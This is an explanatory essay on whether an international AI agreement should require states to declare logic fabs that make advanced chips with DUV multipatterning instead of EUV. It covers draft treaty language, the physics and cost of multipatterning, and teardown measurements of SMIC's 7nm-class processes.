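# Should logic fabs that use DUV multipatterning be declared under an AI agreement?

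## What would it mean to declare a logic fab, and where do current proposals draw the line?

Logic fabs are factories that make processors on silicon wafers. A small number of them produce the chips that companies use to train and run large AI systems, so several proposals for an international AI agreement would have those fabs monitored. Such an agreement must define which fabs are declarable, meaning that a state must report them, with specified details, to the agreement's authority or to the other parties. The most convenient criterion is whether a fab has extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, because only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells them. But China's largest contract chipmaker, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), has made 7nm-class chips without EUV machines. It used older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and exposed the critical layers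 several times, a technique called multipatterning. A rule based only on EUV machines would therefore miss SMIC's fabs, while one that covered every fab with DUV machines would include a large part of the world's chip industry.

### How a fab makes an AI chip

A modern logic fab builds circuits one layer at a time on silicon wafers, which are polished discs 300 millimetres across. For each layer, machines deposit a thin film, coat it with a light-sensitive resist and project a pattern onto the resist through a mask. A developer liquid washes away part of the resist, and an etching machine then cuts the film wherever the resist is gone. The fab repeats this dozens of times, first for the transistors and then for the wiring above them, and a wafer of advanced processors takes months to make. The finished wafer carries many copies of the same circuit, which a saw separates into dies. Memory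 fabs use similar equipment but print huge arrays of identical storage cells.

Lithography, the step that projects a circuit's pattern onto the wafer, determines how close together the circuit's lines can be. The finest spacing a machine can print in one exposure scales with the wavelength of its light divided by its numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the optics gather. DUV immersion machines use 193 nm light and have a thin layer of water between the last lens and the wafer, which raises the aperture to 1.35. The most common EUV machines use 13.5 nm light and have an aperture of 0.33. The ratio is about 143 nm for the DUV machine and 41 nm for the EUV machine, so a single EUV exposure can in principle resolve detail about 3.5 times finer.

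EUV's finer resolution is very hard to achieve. An EUV machine generates 13.5 nm light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second. Air and glass both absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors instead of lenses. Only ASML makes EUV machines commercially. DUV immersion machines are older and far more widespread. Both ASML and Japan's Nikon make them, and fabs use them for memory and for many processors that have nothing to do with AI. Multipatterning lets a DUV fab close much of the resolution gap, but it adds processing steps to every wafer.

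Chipmakers group their processes into generations, or nodes, and name each one after a length, such as 28nm, 7nm or 5nm. Decades ago the figure roughly matched a dimension on the chip, but it no longer does. On the first 7nm process of Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest maker of chips that other firms design, the pitch of the transistor gates (the distance from one to the next) is about 57 nm and the pitch of the tightest wires is about 40 nm. In 2021 Intel took a process it had been calling a version of 10nm and renamed it "Intel 7". It is also impossible to tell from the label which machines were used, since TSMC made its first 7nm chips in 2018 with DUV alone and brought EUV into a variant the year after. If a treaty used "7nm" without defining it, chipmakers could change which processes it covered by renaming them.

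An AI accelerator, a processor built for the matrix arithmetic of training and running AI models, needs more than a logic fab. The Nvidia H100, whose computing power is a common unit in this field (the "H100-equivalent"), has a logic die of just over 800 square millimetres that does the arithmetic. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the die hold 80 gigabytes and feed it data. An advanced package joins the two through very dense wiring. Each part has its own bottleneck. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a comparison of proposed AI agreements, count three producers of HBM (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) and describe TSMC's packaging as having no current alternative at comparable scale or yield. The choice between DUV and EUV matters most for the logic die, which is also where a state with limited access to foreign equipment has to start.

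### What a declaration does

In arms control, declaring something means reporting it oneself, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses the word in the same sense for AI computing. The most developed model is nuclear. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that states under the non-proliferation treaties report the amount and location of all nuclear material on their territory, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visit the reported sites to measure, count and film. The reports give inspectors stated quantities to check their measurements against and identify the sites for routine inspection.

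A duty to declare also changes what an accuser has to prove. If a state must report every site of a certain kind, an unreported site breaks the agreement whatever goes on inside it. The other parties need to show only that the site exists and meets the criteria. Baker and colleagues similarly note that an agreement can define a refusal to cooperate as a procedural violation, which stops a state from denying access and then citing the absence of evidence in its defence.

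Declarations can leave out facilities that a country wants to hide. The IAEA's earlier system concentrated on declared facilities and, in Baker's account, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones; Iraq came close to acquiring a nuclear weapon despite inspections. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the agency learned of hidden sites mainly or entirely from national intelligence services. An authority that receives declarations therefore also needs an independent way to detect undeclared sites. For fabs, the choice of marker matters most for this task, because some machines are much easier to trace than others.

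In Baker's application of the scheme to AI chips, a state could cheat by under-reporting the output of its declared machines, installing undeclared machines inside a declared fab, or building a fab in secret. These acts are cheating only because the state has a duty to declare. If a fab fell outside the criteria, its owner could run it openly and report nothing without breaking the agreement. Satellite images of the fab would not be evidence of a violation, and inspectors would have no right to request a visit unless the agreement granted one separately. Baker calls it an open question which chips and equipment an agreement would need to monitor.

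### MIRI's draft and its unwritten annex

As of October 2026, no international agreement known to be in force obliges a state to declare its logic fabs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the proposal that comes closest to treaty language. It is a draft by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations and monitor any group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s.

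That limit is low, which is why the draft covers the factory as well as the data centre. Roughly sixty dies the size of an H100's fit on one wafer. Even if half of them failed, the rest, once packaged with memory, would exceed the largest cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored. Inspectors who started at the data centre would always be looking for chips that had already left the fab, so Article VI tracks each chip from fabrication through testing, packaging, sale and installation.

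Article VI of the draft agreement covers facilities "determined to be producing or potentially producing AI chips and relevant hardware". A bracketed note leaves the monitoring methods and the precise definitions of production facilities, AI chips and relevant hardware to an annex that nobody has written. The draft is much more specific about data centres. Article V gives each party 120 days to submit a register of its chip clusters, with locations, quantities and serial numbers, and requires an update every 90 days. Article VI requires no such register for fabs and does not specify who "determines" that a plant potentially produces AI chips. A duty to declare logic fabs would fit the structure of the agreement well, but the annex would have to create it.

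Whether the draft covers DUV fabs depends on how "potentially" is read. Article II defines "advanced computer chips" as those made on processes at least as advanced as 28nm and treats AI chips as a subset of them, so a fab limited to coarser processes cannot produce AI chips under the draft. The widest reading would therefore cover every logic fab at 28nm or finer, including plants that make parts for routers and cars, while the narrowest would cover only fabs with EUV machines. SMIC's 7nm-class lines, which are well inside the 28nm boundary but use no EUV machines, would be covered by the widest reading but not the narrowest. Scher and colleagues use the 28nm figure chiefly to restrict sales to states outside the agreement, not as a test of which fabs to monitor, so it does not settle which reading is right.

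They also concede that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips. For data centres, they instead measure a cluster's total computing power, whatever its owner calls the chips. That doesn't work at a fab, where there is no cluster yet. Their commentary suggests that inspectors could recognise today's AI chips by their large HBM capacity and their matrix-multiplication units. This seems right at the packaging plant, but the memory has not yet been added at the logic fab, so an inspector there would have to go by the design of the die. A test based on what a fab makes today also misses what it could make next year, which is presumably why the drafters wrote "potentially".

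The annex would determine which equipment parties can trade freely, as well as who gets inspected. Under Article VI, equipment for making AI chips may move between parties only with the consensus of the Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China, while equipment for making other advanced chips may move without restriction. DUV immersion machines can make both kinds of chip. The draft's definition of AI chip manufacturing equipment lists lithography in general, along with deposition, etching, metrology and packaging tools, and does not single out EUV. If the annex treats DUV immersion machines as AI equipment, each transfer would need agreement between Washington and Beijing. Otherwise, a party could buy as many as its suppliers will sell.

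A mistake in the annex would also be hard to correct. If delay would pose a security risk, the draft lets the head of its technical body make immediate changes, lasting up to thirty days, to the training thresholds, the size of a monitored cluster and the boundaries of restricted research. But the definition of a chip production facility can be changed only through the ordinary procedure, in which either founding member has a veto. If the original definition left out SMIC's fabs, China could veto adding them later.

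In their notes on Article VI, Scher and colleagues argue that monitoring is feasible because the supply chain is concentrated. They note that TSMC fabricates around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips that go into AI hardware, mostly on versions of its 5nm process, which perhaps two or three plants support, and that ASML is the only source of EUV machines. They caution that China has an emerging domestic supply chain that "produces some notable AI chips", but still judge monitoring to be quite feasible. They recommend starting with HBM production, logic die fabrication and the later steps, together with key inputs such as EUV machines. They therefore list EUV machines as something to track alongside the fabs, not as the criterion for which fabs count.

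### What other proposals offer

Much of the rest of the literature mentions fabs, usually in a line or two. Koopmanschap and Barten tabulate eight proposals, including the MIRI draft, and find that six include some form of chip production tracking and three include fab inspections. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests on-site inspections to establish how many chips a plant makes and what kind. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds checks that a fab has the capacity its owner claims and has no unauthorised production. Both assume that someone has already decided which plants to inspect. Their passages on fab inspection, Baker's chip-tracking scheme and Article VI of the MIRI draft all lack a node, pitch or type of machine that would bring a fab under the rules.

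A total ban on new AI chips would still require deciding which fabs to declare. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) outlines a moratorium on chip production and argues that rival states could easily verify it, because they would only need to establish that nobody is making new cutting-edge chips. It describes production as concentrated in "dozens of highly advanced chip fabs" and gives EUV machines as an example of equipment to restrict. But the moratorium would need a definition of "cutting-edge" before it could be applied to a fab. A plant that makes phone processors on a 7nm-class line would first have to be put on the list, and then either close or show that it makes nothing else.

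Koopmanschap and Barten come closest to an argument about the fabs themselves. They think today's regime could halt production at any fab that inspectors cannot track, because only a handful of relevant plants exist. They also think covert fabs cannot make frontier AI chips, because a fab capable of making them is too large and complex to build in secret. Both claims are plausible, but neither covers SMIC, whose fabs are large and well known. It is still unclear whether the agreement would count those fabs.

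### The case for an EUV-only threshold

The simplest way to fill the annex would be an EUV-only threshold, under which a logic fab must be declared only if it has EUV machines. None of the works above proposes this, but it is one possible reading of texts that cite ASML's monopoly as evidence that monitoring is feasible. It also has more merit than its critics might acknowledge.

Its greatest advantage is that an authority could check whether declarations were complete, and the lack of such a check undid early nuclear safeguards. The authority could compare each state's declaration with the records of ASML, the only company that sells the machines. Any machine that appeared in those records but in no declared fab would need explaining. Few arms control regimes have had such a good check on completeness. Uranium, by comparison, comes from many sources, and Baker lists the concentration of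 the chip supply chain as one way AI differs from the nuclear case.

EUV machines are also very hard to hide. Each is about the size of a bus, weighs well over a hundred tonnes and costs more than $100 million. ASML's engineers assemble it on site and return regularly to service it, so a state that diverted one would have to do without ASML's spare parts and staff, or persuade the company and its engineers to keep quiet. DUV immersion machines are also large and expensive, but fabs have been buying them for about two decades, and some are sold second-hand.

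Possession of an EUV machine is a clear yes-or-no legal test. An inspector can establish it without learning the pitch of the customer's wires or the recipe for an etching step. Chipmakers guard such details closely, and Baker lists the protection of commercial secrets among the pressures that have shaped every negotiation over verification. A company also could not escape the rule by renaming a process.

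If TSMC's market share is close to the figure Scher and colleagues give, the rule would cover nearly all the computing power relevant to an agreement with a short list of sites. Makers of car chips, microcontrollers and display drivers would not be inspected. Many of the declarable fabs would be in Taiwan, which complicates any agreement between states. However, Taiwan already admits IAEA inspectors through a trilateral arrangement with the United States and the agency, even though it is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

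The history of nuclear verification gives some support for starting with a narrow rule. According to Baker, all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones, and non-proliferation inspections covered only research reactors before they covered every nuclear facility in a state. A narrow rule that governments accept this year may be worth more than a broad one that takes a decade to negotiate. Under the MIRI draft, though, widening the rule would be subject to the veto, so the nuclear precedent is a weaker argument for starting narrow there.

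An EUV-only threshold rests on the premise that nobody can make AI accelerators in worrying numbers without EUV. ASML has not shipped an EUV machine to any customer in China because it has no Dutch export licence to do so. Under this threshold, China, one of the two states that would lead MIRI's proposed coalition, would have no logic fab to declare, and SMIC would go on making 7nm-class chips in plants the agreement didn't cover.

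## How does multipatterning print what a DUV machine cannot resolve?

No DUV machine, including SMIC's, can print the finest lines of a 7nm-class chip in one exposure. A fab without EUV prints a coarser pattern and then multiplies it, either by exposing the same layer again with the pattern shifted sideways or by depositing thin films that turn each printed line into two or four. Each exposure stays within the machine's optical limit. Most of the extra work is in the steps around the exposure, and it grows quickly as the lines get closer together.

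### The limit of a single exposure

Lithographers usually give resolution as a half-pitch, which is half the distance from one line to the next. If lines and gaps are equally wide, it is also the width of a line. The smallest half-pitch that one exposure can print follows from a formula that engineers call the Rayleigh criterion, which appears in ASML's *CD = k1 • λ / NA*:

half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

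The machine fixes the wavelength and the numerical aperture. The factor k1 is a dimensionless number that covers everything else in the process. A fab can lower k1, for example by changing how the light falls on the mask, as ASML's *Pushing k1 further* explains, but not below its physical limit of 0.25.

Diffraction sets that limit. A mask with evenly spaced lines splits the light passing through it into separate beams, and the closer the lines, the further apart the beams spread. The lens must collect at least two neighbouring beams, because the lines on the wafer are the interference pattern those beams form when they meet. In units of numerical aperture, the separation between the beams is the wavelength divided by the pitch. The lens can accept a separation of at most twice its numerical aperture, with one beam at each edge. The smallest pitch is therefore 0.5 × wavelength / numerical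 aperture, and the smallest half-pitch is 0.25 × wavelength / numerical aperture. At any finer pitch, only one beam gets through and the light on the wafer is even, so no lines print, even with a longer exposure or a better resist.

For a DUV immersion machine, 0.25 × 193 / 1.35 gives a half-pitch of about 36 nm, or a pitch of about 72 nm. The first model with an aperture of 1.35 demonstrated a half-pitch of 36.5 nm, according to *ASML Ships TWINSCAN XT:1900i Lithography System for Volume Production* (2007). Mass production needs more margin, and ITRS's *Lithography* (2011), part of a joint chip-industry forecast, put the working limit at a half-pitch of 40 nm, or a pitch of 80 nm. In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, a teardown by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) found middle wiring layers at a pitch of 80 to 82 nm on SMIC's newest process. They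 note that designers of leading-edge chips place such layers at the limit of one DUV exposure.

Newer DUV machines have not changed this limit. The aperture cannot exceed the refractive index of the water under the lens, which is 1.44, and ASML's product page for the *TWINSCAN NXT:2000i*, a machine from about a decade later, still lists 1.35 as the industry's highest. Since 2007, the machines have instead become faster and more accurate at aligning one exposure to another, the two properties that multipatterning depends on.

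The same formula gives an EUV machine with an aperture of 0.33 a theoretical half-pitch of about 10 nm. Semiconductor Engineering's *Manufacturing Bits* reports that in practice such machines resolve a half-pitch of about 13 nm, or a pitch of 26 nm. Part of the shortfall comes from randomness. An EUV photon carries about 14 times the energy of a DUV photon, so the same dose of energy contains far fewer photons, and a small feature may by chance receive too few to print properly. IRDS's *Lithography* (2020), from the roadmap that succeeded ITRS, reports that the resulting defects, such as missing holes and bridges between lines, are what limit the usable resolution of EUV. Fabs can suppress these defects with a higher dose, but each wafer then takes longer.

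### Exposing a layer twice

Litho-etch-litho-etch is the most direct form of multipatterning. Suppose a layer needs lines at a pitch of 40 nm. Designers assign alternate lines to two masks, so that each mask has a pitch of 80 nm, which a DUV machine can print. The fab covers the layer with a hard mask, a durable film that holds a pattern after the resist is gone, and puts resist on top. It exposes the first mask, develops the resist, etches the lines into the hard mask and strips off the remaining resist. Then it applies fresh resist and exposes the second mask, with its lines midway between those already in the hard mask. A second etch adds these lines to the hard mask, and a final etch transfers the combined pattern into the layer below.

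With a third or fourth mask, the fab can pack lines even closer together, but the gap between neighbouring lines depends on how accurately the exposures are aligned. If lines and gaps should both be 20 nm wide and the second exposure lands 3 nm too far to the right, the gaps alternate between 23 nm and 17 nm across the whole chip. Siemens' *Multi-patterning options for 5nm and below* gives this problem as the reason the most advanced nodes need self-aligned methods, whatever light the machine uses.

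### Letting a film set the spacing

Self-aligned double patterning (SADP) replaces the second exposure with a deposited film. For a final pitch of 40 nm, the steps are as follows.

1. The fab prints temporary ridges, called mandrels, at a pitch of 80 nm and trims each to a width of 20 nm.
2. It deposits a film 20 nm thick that coats the tops and sides of the mandrels and the floor between them evenly.
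3. It etches straight down until the film has gone from every horizontal surface. The film on the sidewalls survives because it is much thicker in the vertical direction. These surviving strips are the spacers.
4. It removes the mandrels with a chemical that leaves the spacers standing.

Each mandrel leaves two spacers, so the number of lines doubles, each 20 nm wide with a 20 nm gap. The fab uses them as a stencil for the layer beneath. Semiconductor Engineering's *Self Aligned Double Patterning Part One* describes a version in which the spacers mark the insulation and the copper wires go in the gaps. Either way, the film's thickness sets the distance between lines, and a fab can control that thickness more tightly than it can align two exposures.

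Self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) runs the spacer sequence twice. The fab again starts with mandrels at a pitch of 80 nm, this time 30 nm wide, and forms spacers 10 nm thick on their sides. It then removes the mandrels and uses the spacers, now at a pitch of 40 nm, as mandrels for a second set of spacers. Removing the first set leaves lines 10 nm wide at a pitch of 20 nm. The DUV machine still makes only one exposure and need not work near its limit. Ahmad and Wagner infer that SMIC prints mandrels at a pitch of 128 nm and divides it by four to make transistor fins (the thin upright ridges of silicon that carry the current) at a pitch of about 32 nm.

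Most of the added work takes place in deposition and etching machines. Sophie Thibaut of the equipment maker Tokyo Electron presented one SAQP sequence that, according to Semiconductor Digest, uses one immersion exposure, two spacer depositions, two wet etches and four plasma etches. A layer that needs no multipatterning takes one exposure and perhaps two etches. A fab that wants to move from double to quadruple patterning therefore needs good deposition and etching equipment at least as much as better lithography.

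Spacers introduce their own error, called pitch walking. If the mandrels in the SADP example come out 22 nm wide, removing them leaves 22 nm gaps, while the gaps between neighbouring mandrels' spacers shrink to 18 nm. A second round of spacers carries this error forward and adds more. Tolerances are therefore tight. Semiconductor Digest reported that for fins at pitches of 18 to 24 nm, the Belgian research centre imec specified lines 7 nm wide that vary by no more than 0.5 nm.

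### Cutting the lines and printing the holes

Spacer methods can make only long parallel lines. Each spacer also wraps around the ends of its mandrel, so the lines join in closed loops. A processor needs separate segments of many lengths, so the fab has to make the breaks with at least one more exposure. SemiWiki distinguishes cut masks, which mark the segments to remove, from keep masks, which mark the segments to leave. Engineers call the opening in the mask a block when it stops the etch that would have formed the line.

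A cut has to sever one line completely without touching the next. With lines and gaps of 20 nm, an opening 40 nm wide can be at most 10 nm off centre before it leaves part of its own line or damages a neighbour. With lines and gaps of 10 nm and an opening 20 nm wide, the margin is 5 nm, and errors in the size of the opening use up some of that. Fabs can tolerate more misalignment by making alternate lines from two materials, so that an etch that removes one leaves the other intact. However, according to SemiWiki, this takes two masks because each material needs its own etch.

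A second exposure also helps cuts and other small holes, such as the vertical connections (vias) between wiring layers, less than it helps lines. It can halve the pitch of a set of lines, but holes spread across two dimensions, so doubling their number reduces their pitch only by a factor of the square root of two, or about 30 percent. IRDS gives the same two figures for double patterning. A single exposure also cannot print holes as close together as lines. ITRS's *Lithography* (2015) lists two immersion exposures for holes at pitches from 100 down to 72 nm, and three or four below that.

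IRDS estimates that the cuts on a 7nm process lie about 51 nm apart. A layer whose lines came from a single exposure can therefore need three or four more exposures for its cuts, though clever layouts and the two-material method reduce that number. The term "quadruple patterning" refers to the division of the pitch, not the number of exposures.

### Which nodes need which technique

The pitch of the tightest wires on a chip shows which technique corresponds to each node name. The table gives approximate pitches, and those for 5nm and 3nm come from the IRDS projections.

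| Process node | Tightest wiring pitch | What those lines need on DUV machines |
|---|---|---|
| 28nm | 90 nm | One exposure |
| 20nm to 14nm | 64 to 52 nm | Double patterning |
| 7nm class | 40 to 36 nm | Double patterning at its limit, or quadruple |
| 5nm | 30 nm | Quadruple patterning |
| 3nm | 24 nm | Quadruple patterning |

Technical sources broadly confirm these boundaries. In an interview for SEMI's *Changes and Challenges Abound Multi Patterning Lithography*, David Abercrombie warned that designers would struggle at 20nm and below without multipatterning or EUV. In *Advanced Patterning*, Applied Materials, a large maker of deposition and etching equipment, describes SADP and SAQP as necessary for some layers between 14nm and 7nm.

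Some 7nm-class processes can make their wires with double patterning, while others need quadruple patterning. imec gives the wiring pitch for this class as 36 to 40 nm, and doubling a pattern printed at the production limit of 80 nm yields 40 nm. TSMC stayed at 40 nm on its first 7nm process and used double patterning. Intel chose 36 nm for the wires of the process it now calls Intel 7, so it had to use quadruple patterning (SAQP). Fins are spaced more tightly than wires, so they need quadrupling sooner.

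A single process also mixes several techniques. Tech Design Forum's *The road to 7nm sees patterning multiply* summarises a 7nm plan by engineers at IBM and the design-software company Cadence. The plan used SAQP for the fins and the first wiring layer, SADP for the gates, and repeated litho-etch steps for the short tungsten straps that link transistors. IRDS expects 5nm and 3nm processes to use EUV, but says immersion quadruple patterning could still be used for some layers.

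"Multipatterning capability" is therefore a poor test for a treaty unless the text specifies how much. Intel was using a second mask at 45nm, but only to cut lines, not to bring them closer together. A fab that doubles a few layers for a 14nm chip may be years from quadrupling fins and wires on the same wafer with an acceptable yield. Memory makers also use multipatterning. They were selling flash chips made with double patterning by 2011, according to ITRS, and Semiconductor Digest reported that SAQP first entered mass production in memory. But a memory array consists mostly of identical repeating lines, which suit spacers well and need few irregular cuts, so a memory fab can have excellent spacer technology and still be unable to make a processor.

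### What the extra steps cost

The most direct drawback of multipatterning is misalignment between exposures, which accumulates. If two exposures each land within 2 nm of their target on the layer beneath, and their errors are independent, the error between them is typically about 2.8 nm. More exposures mean more pairs of edges that can be misaligned. Semiconductor Engineering's *Multi Patterning Problems Grow* notes that an error of even 1 nm can change a device's electrical behaviour. IRDS allows an overlay error of 3.6 nm at the 7nm node and 2.4 nm at 3nm.

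Overlay is one part of edge placement error, the difference between where an edge should be and where it ends up. IRDS's *Lithography & Patterning* (2023) cites simulations in which overlay accounts for 40 percent of the tolerable error and line roughness for another 25 percent. Newer machines have greatly reduced overlay. ASML's 2007 model had an overlay of 4.6 nm, and Raaijmakers (2021) traces the later decline from 3 nm in 2010 to 1 nm. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2100i* gives 0.9 nm if one machine makes all the exposures and 1.3 nm if the wafer moves between matched machines. The error on real wafers is larger than these specifications because films and heat distort the silicon between exposures. Export rules already use overlay to determine which DUV machines need a licence.

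Every additional exposure also takes machine time. The model that Raaijmakers describes handles 295 wafers an hour. If a layer needs four exposures, that falls to about 74. EUV machines of the period processed 135 to 145 wafers an hour with a single exposure per layer. A fab that depends on multipatterning therefore needs more lithography, deposition and etching tools for the same output.

The wafers also spend longer in the fab. A common industry rule of thumb is a day or more per mask, so twenty extra masks would add about three weeks. That delays deliveries. It also slows learning, because engineers who change an early step wait longer to see whether the finished chips improve.

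More steps also mean more chances to ruin a chip. Suppose SAQP adds six steps to a layer and a fab uses it on five layers, for 30 extra steps. If each step succeeds 99 percent of the time and failures are independent, 74 percent of chips survive the extra steps (0.99<sup>30</sup> ≈ 0.74). With 60 extra steps, only 55 percent survive. If the fab raises the success rate of each step to 99.9 percent, 97 percent survive the original 30. These numbers are only illustrative, because in a real fab defect rates vary by step and large chips are more likely to have a defect than small ones. Even so, small differences in the success rate of each step can give two fabs with the same machines and recipe very different yields.

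Chris Mack, co-founder of Fractilia, which measures random variation in chip patterns, gave a rule of thumb for the total cost in an interview for Tom's Hardware's *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing*. When the industry began to adopt EUV, the conventional wisdom was that one EUV exposure cost about as much as three immersion exposures and less than four. By that count, an SAQP layer with two cut exposures costs about as much as a single EUV exposure, and one with three cut exposures costs more.

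The rule is rough. It dates from the start of the transition and assumes that EUV can finish the layer in one pass. At the finest pitches it often can't, and the 2023 IRDS edition concludes that chipmakers will keep using multipatterning alongside EUV, choosing between them layer by layer. Mack's count also leaves out the cost of larger chips. Designers can leave more space around each feature to tolerate misalignment, but this makes each chip larger, so fewer fit on a wafer that costs tens of thousands of dollars.

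For a company that can buy either machine, EUV becomes cheaper than DUV at roughly three to four exposures per layer. A fab that cannot buy EUV machines will keep adding exposures for as long as someone will pay for the chips, so this crossover point is not the limit of what DUV can make.

### Where the method runs out

For patterns made only of lines, the optics set no obvious limit on pitch. SAQP can in principle reach a pitch of about 20 nm, finer than the 24 nm that IRDS lists for the wires of a 3nm process. The 2015 ITRS includes immersion octuple patterning, which halves the pitch again, among the options for half-pitches below 11 nm.

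Holes and cuts become hard to print much earlier. If one immersion exposure can print holes 100 nm apart, the square-root rule implies that the number of exposures needed is about (100 nm / required pitch)². IRDS puts the minimum hole pitch at 51 nm for the 7nm node, 42 nm for 5nm and 34 nm for 3nm, so a fully packed grid would need about four, six and nine exposures respectively. Actual counts are lower because real chips leave many positions empty and self-aligned vias let one large opening replace several small ones. The steep rise still helps explain why IRDS lists hole patterns among the first uses of EUV.

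Specialists disagree about how far a fab could get with DUV alone. Mack finds it hard to believe that a 3nm or 2nm process could be economically viable without EUV, although he thinks Chinese firms could get a long way if they had the full range of immersion equipment and designed their chips around it. Ahmad and Wagner sketch a successor to SMIC's current process that would match the transistor density of TSMC's 5nm generation using only DUV machines, but would require moving at least one more wiring layer to SAQP. They think each change is plausible on its own, but expect the combination to take longer, cost more and leave less margin for error than SMIC's last transition. They also outline a further generation, with the power wiring moved to the back of the wafer, that would be denser still but not cost-competitive with the leading foundries.

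These views conflict less than they seem to, because Mack is judging whether a process could pay for itself, while Ahmad and Wagner are mostly judging whether SMIC could build it. The American memory maker Micron offers some evidence on the commercial question. It kept its DRAM competitive for years using only immersion machines while its rivals adopted EUV, and Mack credits it with pushing the older technology further than any other memory maker. Micron still adopted EUV for its newest generation, and says EUV helped it fit over 30 percent more bits on each wafer than the previous generation. Unlike Micron, some fabs cannot buy EUV machines. They can continue with DUV, as Tom's Hardware points out, if they accept larger dies, lower yields and longer manufacturing times.

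## What has SMIC made without EUV, and at what yield and cost?

Since 2022, SMIC has put three generations of 7nm-class process into production with DUV immersion machines. The newest packs transistors about as densely as a TSMC process that uses EUV for some layers. Anyone with a good electron microscope can measure a chip from a retail phone, but yields and costs are much harder to establish. SMIC does not publish them for each process, and most of the figures in circulation trace back to a handful of unnamed people.

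### From a Bitcoin miner to the Kirin 9030

SMIC's first known 7nm-class chip was a Bitcoin-mining processor made for MinerVa. The chip-analysis firm TechInsights took the chip apart in 2022 and still placed TSMC, Intel and Samsung two nodes ahead of SMIC, according to a summary in TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #SMIC*. A mining chip is an easy first product because it is small, repeats one circuit many times and needs little memory. It is therefore weaker evidence of what a process can do than a phone processor is.

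Until late 2020, Huawei was one of TSMC's largest customers, and TSMC made its Kirin 9000 chip on a 5nm process. Export controls ended that arrangement. In 2023 Huawei released a new phone processor, the Kirin 9000S, which SMIC made on its second-generation process, N+2. According to Fortune (2024), the chip was much more advanced than US officials had thought possible under the controls. It came about five years after TSMC's first 7nm chips. heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* repeats the common view that N+2 closely copies TSMC's first 7nm process.

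For the next two years Huawei's flagship phones stayed on N+2. In December 2024 Fortune carried a Bloomberg report that Huawei was unlikely to get past 7nm until at least 2026, and that SMIC had trouble with yield and reliability. The third generation, N+3, appeared in late 2025 in the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 phones. Observers had guessed that the chip used a 5nm process, a 6nm process or an improved N+2. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) used measurements of the chip to show that it was made on N+3, and described N+3 as a scaled-down version of SMIC's 7nm-class technology.

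### What the teardowns measured

In a June 2026 teardown, Ahmad and Wagner photographed the whole Kirin 9030 die, then cut thin slices through it and imaged them with a transmission electron microscope. Some slices ran across the transistor fins and others across the gates, because each direction shows only half of the wiring layers. For comparison, they did the same to the MediaTek Helio G99, a budget phone processor made on TSMC's N6 process. N6 is a refinement of TSMC's 7nm generation and uses EUV for several layers.

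They calculated density from standard cells, the small blocks of transistors that designers assemble into logic. The measure weights a simple logic gate at 60 percent and a flip-flop, which stores one bit, at 40 percent. Most of the N+2 values in the table follow from the percentage changes that Ahmad and Wagner report. The N+2 density also depends on the assumption that cells are laid out the same way in both SMIC processes.

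| | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 63 nm | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Height of a standard cell | 252 nm | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| Pitch of the lowest wiring layer | 40 nm | 32.5 nm | 40 nm |
| Pitch of the second layer | 42 nm | 38 nm | 57 nm |
| Pitch of the third layer | 42 nm | 40 nm | 40 nm |
| Million transistors per mm² | about 93 | 113.4 | 107.7 |

N+3 and N6 have the same gate pitch, so SMIC's 5 percent lead in density comes entirely from its shorter cells. One reason the cells are shorter is that SMIC places the contact to each gate directly above the working part of the transistor, whereas TSMC puts it to one side on N6. A processor core in the Kirin 9030 provides a rough check on these measurements. Huawei carried the core's design over almost unchanged from its last N+2 chip, and the core's area fell by about 22 percent. The new gate pitch and cell height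 alone predict a fall of 18 percent, and tighter layout probably explains the rest.

The wiring shows how SMIC made N+3 without EUV. At 32.5 nm, the lowest layer is too fine for double patterning (SADP), and its lines alternate slightly in width, which fits quadruple patterning (SAQP). The next two layers, at 38 and 40 nm, fit SADP but are at the limit of what it can produce. Nothing in the N6 slices required quadruple patterning. N+3 also has taller and narrower fins than N6, about 9.5 times as high as they are wide, compared with 7.8 times. Such fins carry current well but are fragile and harder to make evenly.

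These numbers come from a few slices of each chip, and Ahmad and Wagner warn that the absolute values are approximate. The slices can distinguish a doubled layer from a quadrupled one, but they cannot show what light a fab used, because a doubled DUV layer and an EUV layer may look alike. The belief that SMIC made N+3 without EUV therefore rests mainly on the fact that ASML has never delivered it an EUV machine, and the measured dimensions are consistent with that. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* reconstructs the complete set of masks and the lithography used at each layer, but TechInsights sells the detailed results to subscribers.

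### What "5nm-class" can fairly mean

News reports have called SMIC's work "5nm" since early 2024. TechInsights found N+3 "significantly less scaled" than the commercial 5nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. Ahmad and Wagner agree, although their headline comparison sounds more favorable to N+3. They put the density of TSMC's 5nm process at about 138 million transistors per mm², which makes N+3 roughly 18 percent less dense.

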